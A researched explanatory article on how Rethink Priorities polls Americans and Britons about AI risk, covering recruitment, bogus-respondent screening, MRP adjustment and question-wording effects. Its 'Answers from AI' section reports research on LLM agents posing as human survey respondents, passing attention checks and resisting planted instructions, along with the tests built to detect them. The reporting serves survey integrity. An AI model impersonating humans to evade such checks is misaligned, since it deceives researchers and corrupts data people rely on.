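# How Rethink Priorities polls the public on AI risk

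## The surveys and how respondents are recruited

Rethink Priorities is an American non-profit think tank that does research for charities and funders on causes such as global poverty, animal welfare and the risks from advanced AI. Since April 2023 its survey team has polled US adults several times, and British adults once, about how they see AI and whether they think it could cause a catastrophe. Jamie Elsey and David Moss lead this work, and their first report was *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023).

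In its report on the British survey, Rethink Priorities gave two practical reasons for polling the public. The public's existing beliefs affect how much outreach to do and how to do it, and they may also determine which AI policies are politically workable. How much a policymaker can learn from any of these polls depends first on who answered them.

| Fieldwork | Panel | Final sample | Main subject |
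|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2023 | Prolific | 2,444 US adults | Pausing and regulating AI; extinction risk |
| 2–3 June 2023 | Prolific | 2,407 US adults | The CAIS statement |
| 31 July–2 August 2024 | Prolific | 1,452 British adults | Likely causes of human extinction, named without prompting |
| July–September 2024 | CloudResearch panels | 4,890 US adults | Pulse Wave 1: charitable causes, including AI risk |
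| February–April 2025 | Not stated | About 5,600 US adults | Pulse Wave 2: the same, with more on AI |

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent researchers and executives signed it. Later that year, Rethink Priorities followed up its June poll with research on why some people disagreed with the CAIS statement.

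Pulse is a general survey about charity and good causes, and one part of it covers AI. In its report on the second wave, Rethink Priorities expected a third wave later in 2025 to show whether worry about AI was levelling off. As of early December 2026, the team appears to have published neither results from a third wave nor a newer AI poll, so the latest fieldwork is more than a year and a half old.

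### Opt-in and probability samples

At least four of these five surveys use opt-in samples, and Pulse Wave 2 presumably does too. People sign up with a company that pays small amounts for answering questionnaires, then choose from the surveys available. There is no way to know how likely a given American was to be included.

In a probability sample, the pollster chooses whom to invite. Pew Research Center, a large non-partisan polling organisation, used a probability sample for the August 2024 survey of the public in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Pew recruits its panel by post. It draws addresses at random from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and invites the adult in each household whose birthday comes next. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,320 adults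 from a probability-based panel, conducted in June and July 2026.

Pew knows each person's probability of selection, so it can calculate how far its sample is likely to differ from the population by chance. For the 5,410 people who answered in August 2024, that margin was 1.6 percentage points either way. Opt-in pollsters don't know these probabilities, so they have to assume that, after statistical adjustment, the people who joined the panel think like the people who didn't.

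Pew too relies on adjustment to make up for missing respondents. Its cumulative response rate was 3%, counting everyone who ignored the original letter or later dropped out. Random selection reliably stops people from volunteering, which prevents a lot of fraud, but it costs more, so much polling has moved to opt-in panels. Pew acknowledges in its May 2026 *Q&A* on threats to polling that an opt-in poll may match a probability poll when the aim is to measure the opinion of all adults on a broad question. It has found opt-in polls much less reliable on young adults and on rare behaviours.

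### Recruitment and screening

Rethink Priorities recruited respondents for its 2023 polls through Prolific, an online pool of paid participants that many academic researchers use. Anyone registered there as an adult living in the United States could take part. Participants received £0.75 for the April poll, which took about five minutes, and £0.60 for the June poll, which took about four. Before entering, they saw only the title "A survey about current attitudes". This was sensible because a title that mentioned AI would have drawn in people with strong feelings about it.

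Elsey and Moss set no quotas and relied on later modelling to correct any imbalance in the sample. To catch people who were clicking without reading, they included two attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer for anyone who reads them. One came near the start and the other towards the end, among ordinary questions about age and education. They excluded anyone who failed either check. Of the 2,523 people who entered the April survey, 2,444 remained after the team removed those who failed a check, did not finish or did not qualify. For June, Rethink Priorities reported 2,503 entrants, of whom 2,407 remained.

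*Pulse* describes a larger project. For its first wave, Rethink Priorities bought its sample through CloudResearch, which supplies respondents from online panels, and this time it set quotas. CloudResearch aimed to match census proportions on age, sex, race, household income, region and education, and to meet a target for party identification based on Gallup polling. Quotas keep a sample from being badly lopsided, but they don't ensure that the young men or retired graduates in it are typical of their groups.

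The screening then went in stages:

1. 8,034 people started the survey.
2. 5,627 were left after the first attention checks. The 2,407 who dropped out here include people who simply quit, so the number is no measure of cheating.
3. 5,207 were left after software from Qualtrics, the survey platform, had looked for bots, duplicate entries and other signs of fraud.
4. 4,890 were left after a last check on the answers themselves. It removed people who repeatedly failed to pick items that almost everyone should pick, and people who repeatedly claimed to know things that do not exist.

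The final sample leaves out 39% of those who started the survey, compared with about 3% in April 2023. Part of the gap may come from the length of the questionnaire and part from Prolific's own vetting, which happens before researchers see any participants. The higher figure does not prove that the result is more reliable, because discarding more people helps only if their answers would have made the result less accurate.

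### Invented items and bogus respondents

In its Pulse survey, Rethink Priorities asked respondents which terms on a list they had heard of. The list included "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the team had made up. Rethink Priorities estimated that 8% of US adults would claim to have heard of it, and got the same figure in the second wave.

That figure describes the sample after screening, so most of the 8% are probably not cheats. The phrase sounds familiar, and Rethink Priorities explains the result by saying that people recognise the separate words. Only about 2% claimed to have heard of "Jim Spacer", an invented public figure. The made-up term is most useful for measuring how often people claim to know a term they haven't heard of. "Longtermism", a real philosophical position, drew 5%, less than the made-up term, so the poll is not good evidence that 5% of Americans have heard of it.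 For effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, 12% claimed awareness. When the team asked those people to explain the term, its estimate of real awareness fell to between 1% and 2%.

Other false claims are harder to explain as honest mistakes. In a 2022 experiment, Pew Research Center asked opt-in respondents whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of the adults under 30 said yes. Pew calls such people bogus respondents, meaning that they make no effort to answer truthfully and want to collect the reward quickly. They tend to answer yes to any question, and many claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because surveys are short of people in those groups and the claim helps them qualify. If so, quotas for those groups give them more reason to lie. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents*, which Pew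 published in 2020, examined the problem using more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources.

The closest outside test of Pulse's screening comes from Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a Pew study of 11,114 opt-in respondents. CloudResearch supplied them in November 2024, two months after the first wave of Pulse closed. Mercer planted four traps that no attentive person should fall into, among them a fictitious social network called Fizzypress and a question about having visited the International Space Station. Of the whole sample, 18% fell for at least one. He also tried Sentry, CloudResearch's own screening system, which flagged nearly half. (Rethink Priorities does not say whether it used Sentry.)

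Before screening, 7% of adults answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, many of them about uncommon things. The traps cut this to 1% and Sentry to 2%, about the level in probability panels. Both methods also reduced, but did not eliminate, people's tendency to pick answers near the top of a list. Being shown first gained an answer 7 points on average before screening and 3 or 4 points after. A third method, which kept only people whom Mercer could match to a file of registered voters, removed 64% of the sample and made matters worse, because many honest people would not give their names.

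Pulse's final check is similar to Mercer's traps but more lenient, since people were not removed for a single false claim. That leniency is right for a term as plausible as "Globally Neutral Advocacy". The 2023 polls had only the two attention checks and Prolific's vetting. Mercer says that many attention checks of the usual kind miss most bogus respondents and wrongly flag some genuine ones.

The remaining bogus respondents probably have little effect on broad majorities in the AI polls, but they can distort the results for small groups, such as the 3% in Pulse Wave 1 who said they worried about AI nearly all the time. Suppose 5% of a sample is bogus and all of them agree with whatever the question proposes. A reported 59% agreement would then mean about 57% among genuine respondents. But if only 1% of genuine respondents would give a certain answer and half of the bogus ones choose it,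 the reported figure would be about 3.5%, more than three times the true one. The June 2023 poll randomly varied whether the scale began with agreement or disagreement, so a habit of picking the first option would not have favoured either side, though a habit of agreeing would still have inflated agreement.

In Mercer's data, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were tied before screening among people who said they had voted in the 2024 election. Screening with the traps put Harris 3 points ahead, and screening with Sentry put her 6 ahead, although Trump had won. The bogus respondents had leaned towards Trump, which hid the over-representation of Harris voters among genuine respondents. Removing bogus respondents can't correct that over-representation.

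### Answers from AI

The political scientist Sean Westwood showed in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) that a coherent set of answers is no longer good evidence that a respondent is human. He built an automated respondent from OpenAI's o4-mini model and a prompt of about 500 words. It adopts a demographic profile, keeps a record of its earlier answers, takes a realistic time to read and types with plausible typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. On a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. The checks in the 2023 polls would have done little to screen it out.

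Whether such agents are answering surveys on commercial panels is disputed. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one questionnaire is the easier task. On Prolific or CloudResearch, an agent would also have to build up an account history and pass checks on its device and behaviour across many surveys. Westwood did not test whether an agent could do this. The journal that had published Westwood rejected their letter; one of the writers works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Prolific also paid for a study, covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, that found probable machine-written text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in about 16% of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and has not let outsiders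 examine its detection tool.

Better evidence arrived in October 2026, when Zhang, Walatka and colleagues published *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught agents but rarely caught humans. Some of these measure typing rhythm, and others hide an instruction in transparent text that only software will read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 6.0% of respondents on Prolific, 10.8% on Connect (a CloudResearch service) and 41.0% of those reached through CloudResearch on Mechanical Turk. With a sample of 200, the Prolific rate was not clearly different from the in-person rate. An agent whose designer knew all the tests in advance escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run,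 and the survey paid $1.

*From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) takes this as proof that AI agents are already corrupting survey data. That seems fair for Mechanical Turk. The numbers are reassuring for Prolific, which supplied three of Rethink Priorities' five samples. Pulse is harder to judge, because CloudResearch draws on sources of very different quality and Rethink Priorities does not name the ones it used. Rethink Priorities' published checks would catch crude bots and duplicate accounts, but a competent agent would read the attention checks correctly and could easily follow an instruction not to claim knowledge of things that don't exist. All the published fieldwork was over by April 2025, before Westwood's paper appeared, so failure rates from late 2026 probably overstate the problem in these surveys, though a new wave would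 be more exposed to it.

Human respondents who get help from a chatbot are a separate and probably more common problem. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Multiple-choice questions are less exposed, since few people would bother to ask a chatbot how much they worry. The British survey calls for more caution because it had people type in three likely causes of human extinction. For Pulse, the team looked for pasted definitions when it judged who really understood effective altruism.

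People also cheat on paid surveys. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports survey researcher Leib Litman's finding that what looks like a bot is often a person in another country with little English, trying to earn money. Duplicate detection and fraud scoring are meant to catch such respondents, but they will miss some.

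Even perfect screening would leave honest respondents who aren't typical of the public. Pew estimated that about 7% of US adults never used the internet in 2021, and no online panel can reach them. Many other people would never answer questionnaires for small payments, and they may feel differently about AI from those who do. Rethink Priorities concedes that Pulse's panel members may differ from other Americans in ways that no demographic adjustment captures, and that the real uncertainty is larger than the margins of error it publishes.

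## Turning a sample into an estimate for the population

Paid survey panels overrepresent some groups and underrepresent others, so Rethink Priorities has to correct its results to make them represent US adults. Its main tool is multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which models how answers vary with demographic traits, then averages the model's predictions, weighting each combination of traits by its share of the population. Each combination, such as women in Ohio aged 25 to 34 with a degree, is called a cell.

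In an invented example with only two cells, 70% of a sample are graduates, of whom 45% support a pause in AI development, and 30% are non-graduates, of whom 57% do. The raw result is 0.70 × 45 + 0.30 × 57, or 48.6%. If only 38% of the adult population are graduates, the estimate should be 0.38 × 45 + 0.62 × 57, or 52.4%, which turns a minority into a majority without changing anyone's answer.

Real polls have to correct for many traits at once, and each added trait multiplies the number of cells. Using 50 states and the District of Columbia, two sexes, six age brackets, three party groups, and five categories each of education, income and race produces 229,500 cells. The April 2023 poll had 2,444 respondents, so nearly all the cells are empty and the pollster can't just average the answers in each one.

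### Predicting the answer in each cell

The regression fills the empty cells by using the whole sample to estimate how much each trait matters. Elsey and Moss used each respondent's state, region, age bracket, education, household income, sex, race and party, along with the Republican share of the state's vote in the 2020 presidential election. They also included two combinations of traits, sex by race and education by age. Combining education with age means the model can reflect the difference if, for example, a degree goes with more support among young people but less among old people.

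For a yes-or-no question, the usual model is a logistic regression, which first gives each cell a score:

score = baseline + slope × state's Republican vote share + adjustments for state, region, age, education, income, sex, race, party, sex by race, and education by age

It then turns the score into a probability of answering yes:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 3 gives 95%, and no combination of traits can push a prediction below 0% or above 100%. A question with several possible answers needs a model that predicts a probability for each, but the rest of the procedure is the same.

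"Multilevel" refers to how the model estimates the adjustments. It treats the state adjustments as draws from one bell curve centred on zero and estimates its width from the data. This produces partial pooling, which pulls a group's estimate towards the average of similar groups, more strongly when the group has fewer respondents.

In a second invented example, all four respondents in a small state say yes, while the average across all states is 50%. Answers have a variance of 0.25 within states, and the true state averages have a variance of 0.01. The first variance is 25 times the second, so the overall average counts as much as 25 extra respondents. The estimate for the state is (4 × 1 + 25 × 0.5) ÷ 29, or about 57%, which is far more believable than 100%. If the state had 100 respondents and 80 of them said yes, the same calculation would give 74%, because the state's own data would outweigh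 the overall average.

A full MRP model makes this correction on the scale of the score. It pulls each state towards what its region and voting record predict, which is better than pulling it towards the national average. However, this makes a small state with truly unusual opinions look more ordinary than it is.

### Averaging over the population

The second step weights the predictions by the number of people in each cell. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for samples of this kind, gives the standard formula. With N_c for the number of adults in cell c and p_c for the model's prediction, it is:

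estimate = (sum of N_c × p_c over all cells) ÷ (sum of N_c over all cells)

An estimate for women, or for people over 65, uses the same formula with the sums restricted to their cells.

The cell sizes come from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which covers every individual-level predictor except party. Elsey and Moss therefore fitted a second multilevel regression to the 2020 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey run from Harvard, to predict party from demographic traits. They used the predictions to split each census cell by party. To use invented numbers again, if a cell holds 10,000 people and the model predicts 45% Democrats, 25% Republicans and 30% others, it becomes three cells of 4,500, 2,500 and 3,000. The team kept a distribution of possible splits so that the final result reflects the uncertainty about party.

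This is a sensible correction, though for the 2023 polls it used the parties people identified with three years earlier. An error in it would have little effect on the estimate of support for a pause, since Elsey and Moss found no clear difference between the parties on that question. It would have more effect on the estimate for federal regulation of AI, which Democrats favoured more than Republicans and independents did.

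### Raking and the people who are offline

Raking is an older way to correct a sample. It gives each respondent a weight and adjusts the weights repeatedly until the sample matches the population on each trait taken separately. If women are 60% of a sample and 51% of the population, each woman gets a weight of 0.85 and each man 1.225. The pollster then does the same for education. This shifts the balance of the sexes slightly, so the pollster adjusts for sex again and repeats the cycle until the sample matches the population on every trait. Raking needs only the population totals for each trait, not for each combination of traits.

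That makes weights useful where MRP gets stuck. A sample recruited online probably contains too many people who are online all day, and the census table has no entry for how often people use the internet. Pew had published national totals for it, however. In both 2023 polls the team asked respondents about their internet use and made a second set of estimates with weights that included it. Rethink Priorities found little if any difference from the MRP results. (It names raking as its weighting method for Pulse; the 2023 reports speak only of weighting.)

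Where internet use made a difference in April 2023, infrequent users were if anything more concerned about AI, so a sample with too many frequent users would have understated public concern. This check is limited, though, because the infrequent users in the sample answer surveys on Prolific and so can't be typical of people who seldom go online.

Roughly 7% of adults never go online, and the team could only argue that this group is small. Some arithmetic supports the argument. Suppose that 51% of online adults support a pause, the figure Elsey and Moss estimated for the whole population. If every offline adult opposed it, support would fall to 47.4% (0.93 × 51), and opposition would rise from 25% to about 30%. If every offline adult supported it, support would rise to 54.4%. Offline adults could therefore bring support below half, but supporters would still outnumber opponents.

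No such bound exists for people who are online but would never join a survey panel, and they are a much larger group.

### What the margins of error cover

Rethink Priorities reports each estimate with a 95% highest density interval, the narrowest range that holds 95% of the probability. Its Bayesian model produces thousands of sets of adjustments that are all reasonably consistent with the data, where a simpler method would produce a single best set. Each set yields a slightly different population average, and the interval describes the spread of these averages. In June 2023, for example, the team estimated that 13% of adults would put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero, with an interval from 11.1% to 14.6%.

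These intervals account for chance variation in who was sampled and for uncertainty in the model's parameters. They assume that the model includes the right traits and that respondents' answers are accurate. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that adjustment methods generally make this second assumption, so a bogus respondent who claims to be a young Hispanic man may even get extra weight.

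The intervals leave out error that can be as large as the error they include. *Online, Opt-in Surveys*, by Goel, Obeng and Rothschild, cites research that compared election polls with the results and found actual errors about twice what sampling theory predicts. A bigger sample won't help much. When Goel, Obeng and Rothschild drew samples of increasing size from their own opt-in survey, accuracy stopped improving well before 1,000 respondents. Pulse Wave 1 has twice as many respondents as the April 2023 poll and therefore narrower intervals, but it isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

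### How well MRP works

Rethink Priorities cites a famous study of the 2012 presidential election to support its choice of method. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (2015), Wang, Rothschild and colleagues surveyed Xbox users during the last 45 days of the campaign, collecting 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample, compared with 47% of the electorate, and people under 30 made up 65%, compared with 19%. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney. After adjustment with MRP, the estimate for the day before the election was 0.6 percentage points from the result. Even for women over 65, few of whom were probably Xbox users, the estimate of Barack Obama's support was 49.5%, one point above the exit poll.

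Votes, however, are unusually easy to predict. Wang and colleagues knew each respondent's party, ideology and 2008 vote, and someone who voted for Obama in 2008 very probably did so again. Opinions about AI have no equivalent predictor. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), a review of adjustment methods, stresses that MRP needs variables that are strongly related to the answer. In April 2023 Elsey and Moss found relatively little demographic variation in how much people worried about AI. If graduates and non-graduates worry about equally, having too many graduates in the sample doesn't bias the estimate, so correcting their number doesn't improve it. Any bias from traits outside the model, such as enthusiasm for technology, remains.

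*Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) formally states the assumption that, among people with the same measured traits, answers follow the same pattern in the sample as in the population. Its example is a Twitter survey in which 46% of married women had kept their surname. MRP lowered the figure to 29% and raking lowered it to 26%. Raking happened to match the sample to the population on combinations of education and decade of marriage, while MRP left a noticeable mismatch because its model had no term for that combination. Rethink Priorities' model has terms for only two combinations of traits. If, say, income mattered in opposite ways for Democrats and Republicans, the model could miss that.

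The tests most like an AI poll had worse results than the Xbox study. In 2014 Goel and colleagues asked about 1,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk 49 questions about social and political attitudes, and compared the results with those of Pew and the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey conducted in person. The median gap was 9.1 percentage points before adjustment, 8.7 after raking, and 7.4 after poststratification with a regression model much like MRP, so even the better method removed less than a fifth of the gap. Some of the remaining gap came from differences in question wording, which were common. Pew and the General Social Survey were themselves 8.6 points apart on 12 questions that both had asked.

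Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) compared opt-in samples with 24 benchmarks and found that the most effective adjustment removed only about 30% of the bias. The choice of variables mattered more than the choice of statistical method, and adding political variables to basic demographics helped. Pew left MRP out of that comparison but tested it afterwards, in *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls*, on the four benchmarks with the largest errors. MRP and raking did equally well for the country as a whole. MRP did much better for Hispanic adults, for whom it removed 12 points more of the bias in an estimate of 2012 turnout, but raking did better for white adults and for those with a high school education or less.

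MRP and weighting correct for much the same traits, so they tend to agree on national figures whether or not the figures are right. The internet-use check was useful because it added another trait, and including party in the model was a good decision for the same reason.

MRP has an uneven record for single states. Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, took 89 policy questions that large surveys had put to at least 25,000 people and treated the answers as the truth. They then drew samples of 1,500, used MRP to estimate opinion in each state, and correlated the estimates with the true values. The average correlation ranged from 0.09 on the worst question to 0.91 on the best, with a median of 0.56. Samples of 3,000 gave hardly better results, but samples of 10,000 did improve them. MRP did well on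 issues such as abortion and gay rights, where states differ a lot and the way a state votes predicts its opinion. AI doesn't look like such an issue. Rethink Priorities has wisely concentrated on national figures and broad demographic groups, and its data aren't a sound basis for mapping worry about AI by state.

An error of several points in either direction would therefore be unsurprising on a national question about AI, whatever the published interval. Such an error would be far too small to erase a lead of 51% to 25%, but it might explain a difference of three or four points between two polls, which makes trends harder to measure.

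### Measuring change in worry

Since April 2023, Rethink Priorities has repeatedly asked US adults how much they worry in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on them and on society. Respondents choose one of five answers, from "not at all" to "nearly all the time". To compare two polls in a single number, Rethink Priorities uses the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a random respondent in one poll gives a higher answer than a random respondent in the other, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means neither group tends to worry more.

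The published percentages are enough to reproduce the main result. The table's last column gives the chance that someone who gave that answer in 2024 worries more than a random respondent from April 2023. This chance is the share of April respondents who gave a lower answer plus half the share who gave the same answer.

| Answer | April 2023 | July–September 2024 | Chance of outranking an April 2023 respondent |
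|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 19% | 13.5% |
| Only a little bit | 44% | 41% | 49% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 27% | 81.5% |
| A lot | 7% | 11% | 95.5% |
| Nearly all the time | Under 1% (counted as 1%) | 3% | 99.5% |

Someone who answered "a fair amount" in 2024, for example, outranks the 27% and the 44% who gave lower answers in April 2023 and ties with 21%, which makes 27 + 44 + 10.5, or 81.5%. Averaging the last column according to the 2024 answers gives 57.6%, which matches the 0.58 that Rethink Priorities reports. (The 2024 figures add up to 101 because of rounding, so the average divides by 101.)

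That number comes from comparing pairs of different people, so it can't show how many individuals changed their minds. In its report on Pulse Wave 2, Rethink Priorities goes beyond this when it explains values of 0.57 and 0.59 as meaning that 57% to 59% of adults would report more worry in 2025 than they would have in 2023. The measure also counts half of the ties as pairs in which the later respondent worries more. In the comparison above, the 2024 respondent worries more in about 43% of pairs and less in 28%, and the two give the same answer in the other 29%. More plainly, the share worrying at least a fair amount rose from 28% to about 41%.

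Worry barely changed between April and June 2023. The probability of superiority was 0.52, with an uncertainty interval that included 0.50, or no change. It was 0.56 for the 2024 wave compared with June 2023. For the 2025 wave, it was 0.59 compared with April 2023 and 0.57 compared with June 2023, but only 0.51 compared with 2024, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.52. In 2025, 29% worried a fair amount, up from 27%, and the share who did not worry at all was still 19%.

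Nearly all of the rise therefore falls between June 2023 and the summer of 2024, when the team also moved from Prolific without quotas to CloudResearch with quotas and stricter screening. MRP corrects for changes in the mix of ages, parties or incomes, but not for other differences between the people who join the two panels. The April poll found that infrequent internet users were more worried, so if CloudResearch's respondents spend less time online than Prolific's, they may already have been more worried before the switch.

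Shifts of this kind have misled pollsters before. Most polls showed large swings during the 2012 presidential campaign, but Gelman, Goel and colleagues found in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that campaign events changed the make-up of the samples more than they changed people's voting intentions.

Even so, some of the rise is probably real. This interval was more than a year long, much longer than the other two, and during it many more people used tools such as ChatGPT and read about their risks. A jump of about 13 points in the share worrying at least a fair amount would also be a large effect for a change of panel alone. It is unclear how much of the rise came from each cause. Rethink Priorities could have found out by asking both panels the question in the same week, but it does not appear to have published such a test.

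## How the wording of questions changes the answers

Rethink Priorities' evidence on question wording has much the same weakness as its evidence on rising worry. In most cases the team compared its own poll with another organisation's, and the two polls differed in date, respondents and answer options as well as in wording. A split-ballot experiment avoids this problem by randomly giving people in the same survey different wordings, so any difference in answers larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. Only a few of the AI questions have been tested this way.

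### Pausing AI development

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in developing the largest AI systems. On 3 April the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. It first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". A few days later YouGov tested whether this one-sided introduction had influenced the result. It gave each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions at random: the question alone, the original text, or the original text followed by critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research.

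Elsey and Moss ran their own version on 14 April. They referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, and added the opposing view of "other technology leaders".

| Poll (2023) | Introduction to the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | The letter and its signatories' fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | None | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter and its signatories' fears | 61% | 19% |
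| YouGov, 7–11 April | The same, plus the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | The letter, plus other leaders' opposing view | 51% | 25% |

(Elsey and Moss give the range of support in YouGov's experiment as 58% to 61%.)

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. But only about 333 people saw each version, so chance alone could produce a gap of 7 points between two versions. The experiment therefore rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one. Support for the same text was also 8 points lower in the second YouGov poll than in the first, a bigger gap than any between the three versions. The second poll had different questions before this one, and the letter was less recent by then.

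Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral text may explain their lower figure. YouGov's experiment is only weak evidence for this, because adding the critics' reply lowered support by one point. Opposition from other technology leaders may persuade people more than opposition from unnamed critics, but Prolific's participants may also be less keen on a pause than YouGov's. Elsey and Moss offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose, but this can't explain much of the gap. Including "don't know" answers, 24% of their respondents took no side, compared with 20% for YouGov's two-sided version. In all five results, supporters outnumber opponents by at least two to one.

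### Regulation, and good against harm

Elsey and Moss's results differ more from those of Monmouth University (2023), which telephoned a probability sample of 805 adults in late January 2023. Monmouth asked whether people would favour a federal agency regulating AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices, and found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. Elsey and Moss asked a very similar question in April and estimated that 70% were in favour and 21% opposed.

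Monmouth's margin of error was 5.7 points, so chance is unlikely to account for all of the 15-point gap. Undecided respondents don't explain it either, since support among people who took a side was 57% in Monmouth's poll and 77% in Elsey and Moss's. Monmouth's interviewers had just asked about armed drones, robotic nurses and AI in nuclear power plants, which would probably have raised support for regulation, not lowered it.

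Two explanations remain plausible. The pause letter and weeks of news about AI came between the polls and may have changed some minds. The respondents may also have differed. Monmouth found 76% support among adults under 35 but just under half among those 35 and older. If older people on Prolific think more like young people than others their age do, Elsey and Moss's estimate would be too high, and adjusting for age would not correct it.

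The widest gap is on whether AI will do more good or harm. In Monmouth's poll, 9% of respondents expected more good than harm, 41% expected more harm, and 46% expected about equal amounts. Elsey and Moss estimated 48% for more good, 31% for more harm, and 19% for about equal amounts.

The date is unlikely to explain a 39-point difference. When Monmouth asked the same question in 2015, 11% expected more good, close to the 9% it found eight years later. The answer options explain part of the gap. Monmouth offered three, while Elsey and Moss added finer grades, which let people who leaned slightly one way say so. But the "equal" share was 27 points lower in April, and even if all of those points had gone to "more good", Monmouth's 9% would rise only to 36%.

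The description of AI may account for some of the rest. Monmouth's interviewers introduced AI as something people sometimes call "computers being able to think for themselves". Elsey and Moss suspect that this phrase brings hostile machines to mind. Later evidence makes it less likely that the phrase alone was responsible. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people on Prolific to read articles about AI that either did or did not describe the systems in human terms. Among the 718 people who read these articles carefully enough to count, the human terms made little or no difference to views of AI's effect on society. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, and their views of AI became clearly more negative.

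That experiment took place in 2026, when most people had some experience of AI to draw on besides the question's wording. In January 2023 many had none, and Monmouth asked what would happen if computer scientists "really were able" to develop such machines. People may therefore have been judging an imagined technology, while by April more of them were thinking of ChatGPT. Interviewers also read out "about equal" last, and people on the telephone sometimes favour the option they heard most recently. Only a split-ballot experiment can separate these effects, and without one neither 9% nor 48% is a reliable estimate of how many Americans were optimistic about AI in early 2023.

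### Seven ways to ask about extinction

Public belief in human extinction from AI can look common or rare, depending on the form of the question.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | How likely is AI to end the human race? (no time limit) | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Elsey and Moss, US, April 2023 | How likely is extinction from AI within 10 years? | 9% at least moderately likely |
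| Elsey and Moss, US, April 2023 | The same, within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, US, June 2023 | What is the percentage chance by 2100? | Mean 26%, median 15%, most common answer about 1% |
| Elsey and Moss, US, April 2023 | Which one cause of extinction is likeliest? | 4% chose AI |
| YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Which causes are likeliest? (up to three from a list) | 17% chose AI |
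| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Which three causes are likeliest in the next 100 years? (no list) | 9% named AI |

The time limit in a question affects the answers. Elsey and Moss found that belief more than doubled when the limit rose from 10 years to 50 in the same survey, so a difference in samples can't explain the increase. YouGov found a similar pattern for extinction from any cause, which 18% of respondents thought at least somewhat likely within a decade and 51% within a millennium.

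Many people also agree casually when a question uses a vague phrase such as "somewhat likely". In the poll that produced the 44% figure for AI, 25% of respondents thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 62% thought the same of an act of God. YouGov noticed that 43% were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction in general early in the survey, but 46% were later concerned about extinction from AI, which is only one way it could happen. Naming a specific cause seems to make people more willing to express concern.

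Asking for a number removes the vagueness, but the mean and the median of the answers can be far apart. Suppose ten people put the chance of extinction at 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 83 per cent. Their mean is 26, their median (halfway between the fifth and sixth answers) is 15, and the most common answer is 1, much as in the June 2023 poll. If the last person said 33 instead of 83, the mean would fall to 21 and the median would stay the same. A few very high answers can therefore raise the mean a lot, and Rethink Priorities rightly warns against reporting it alone. "The average American sees a 26% chance of extinction" would be a poor summary of a poll in which 13% answered zero and, as Moss later added in a comment, about 30% gave a figure from 0% to 4%.

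Verbal and numerical answers also differ. Rethink Priorities reports that 66% of adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely" in April, apparently on the 10-year question, yet only 13% put the chance at exactly zero in June. The June question covered a longer period, which explains some of the difference. Many people probably also use "not at all likely" to mean a small chance.

Although 4% of respondents chose AI as the single likeliest cause of extinction, many more could believe that it poses a risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% from AI and 30% from nuclear war would choose nuclear war, the answer 42% gave. This format ranks the threats but doesn't measure how likely people think each one is to cause extinction.

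### Answers in people's own words

In its British survey, Rethink Priorities had people type their answers instead of choosing from a list. This comes closer to measuring salience, which is how much an issue occupies people's minds without prompting, but someone then has to turn 1,452 people's written answers into numbers.

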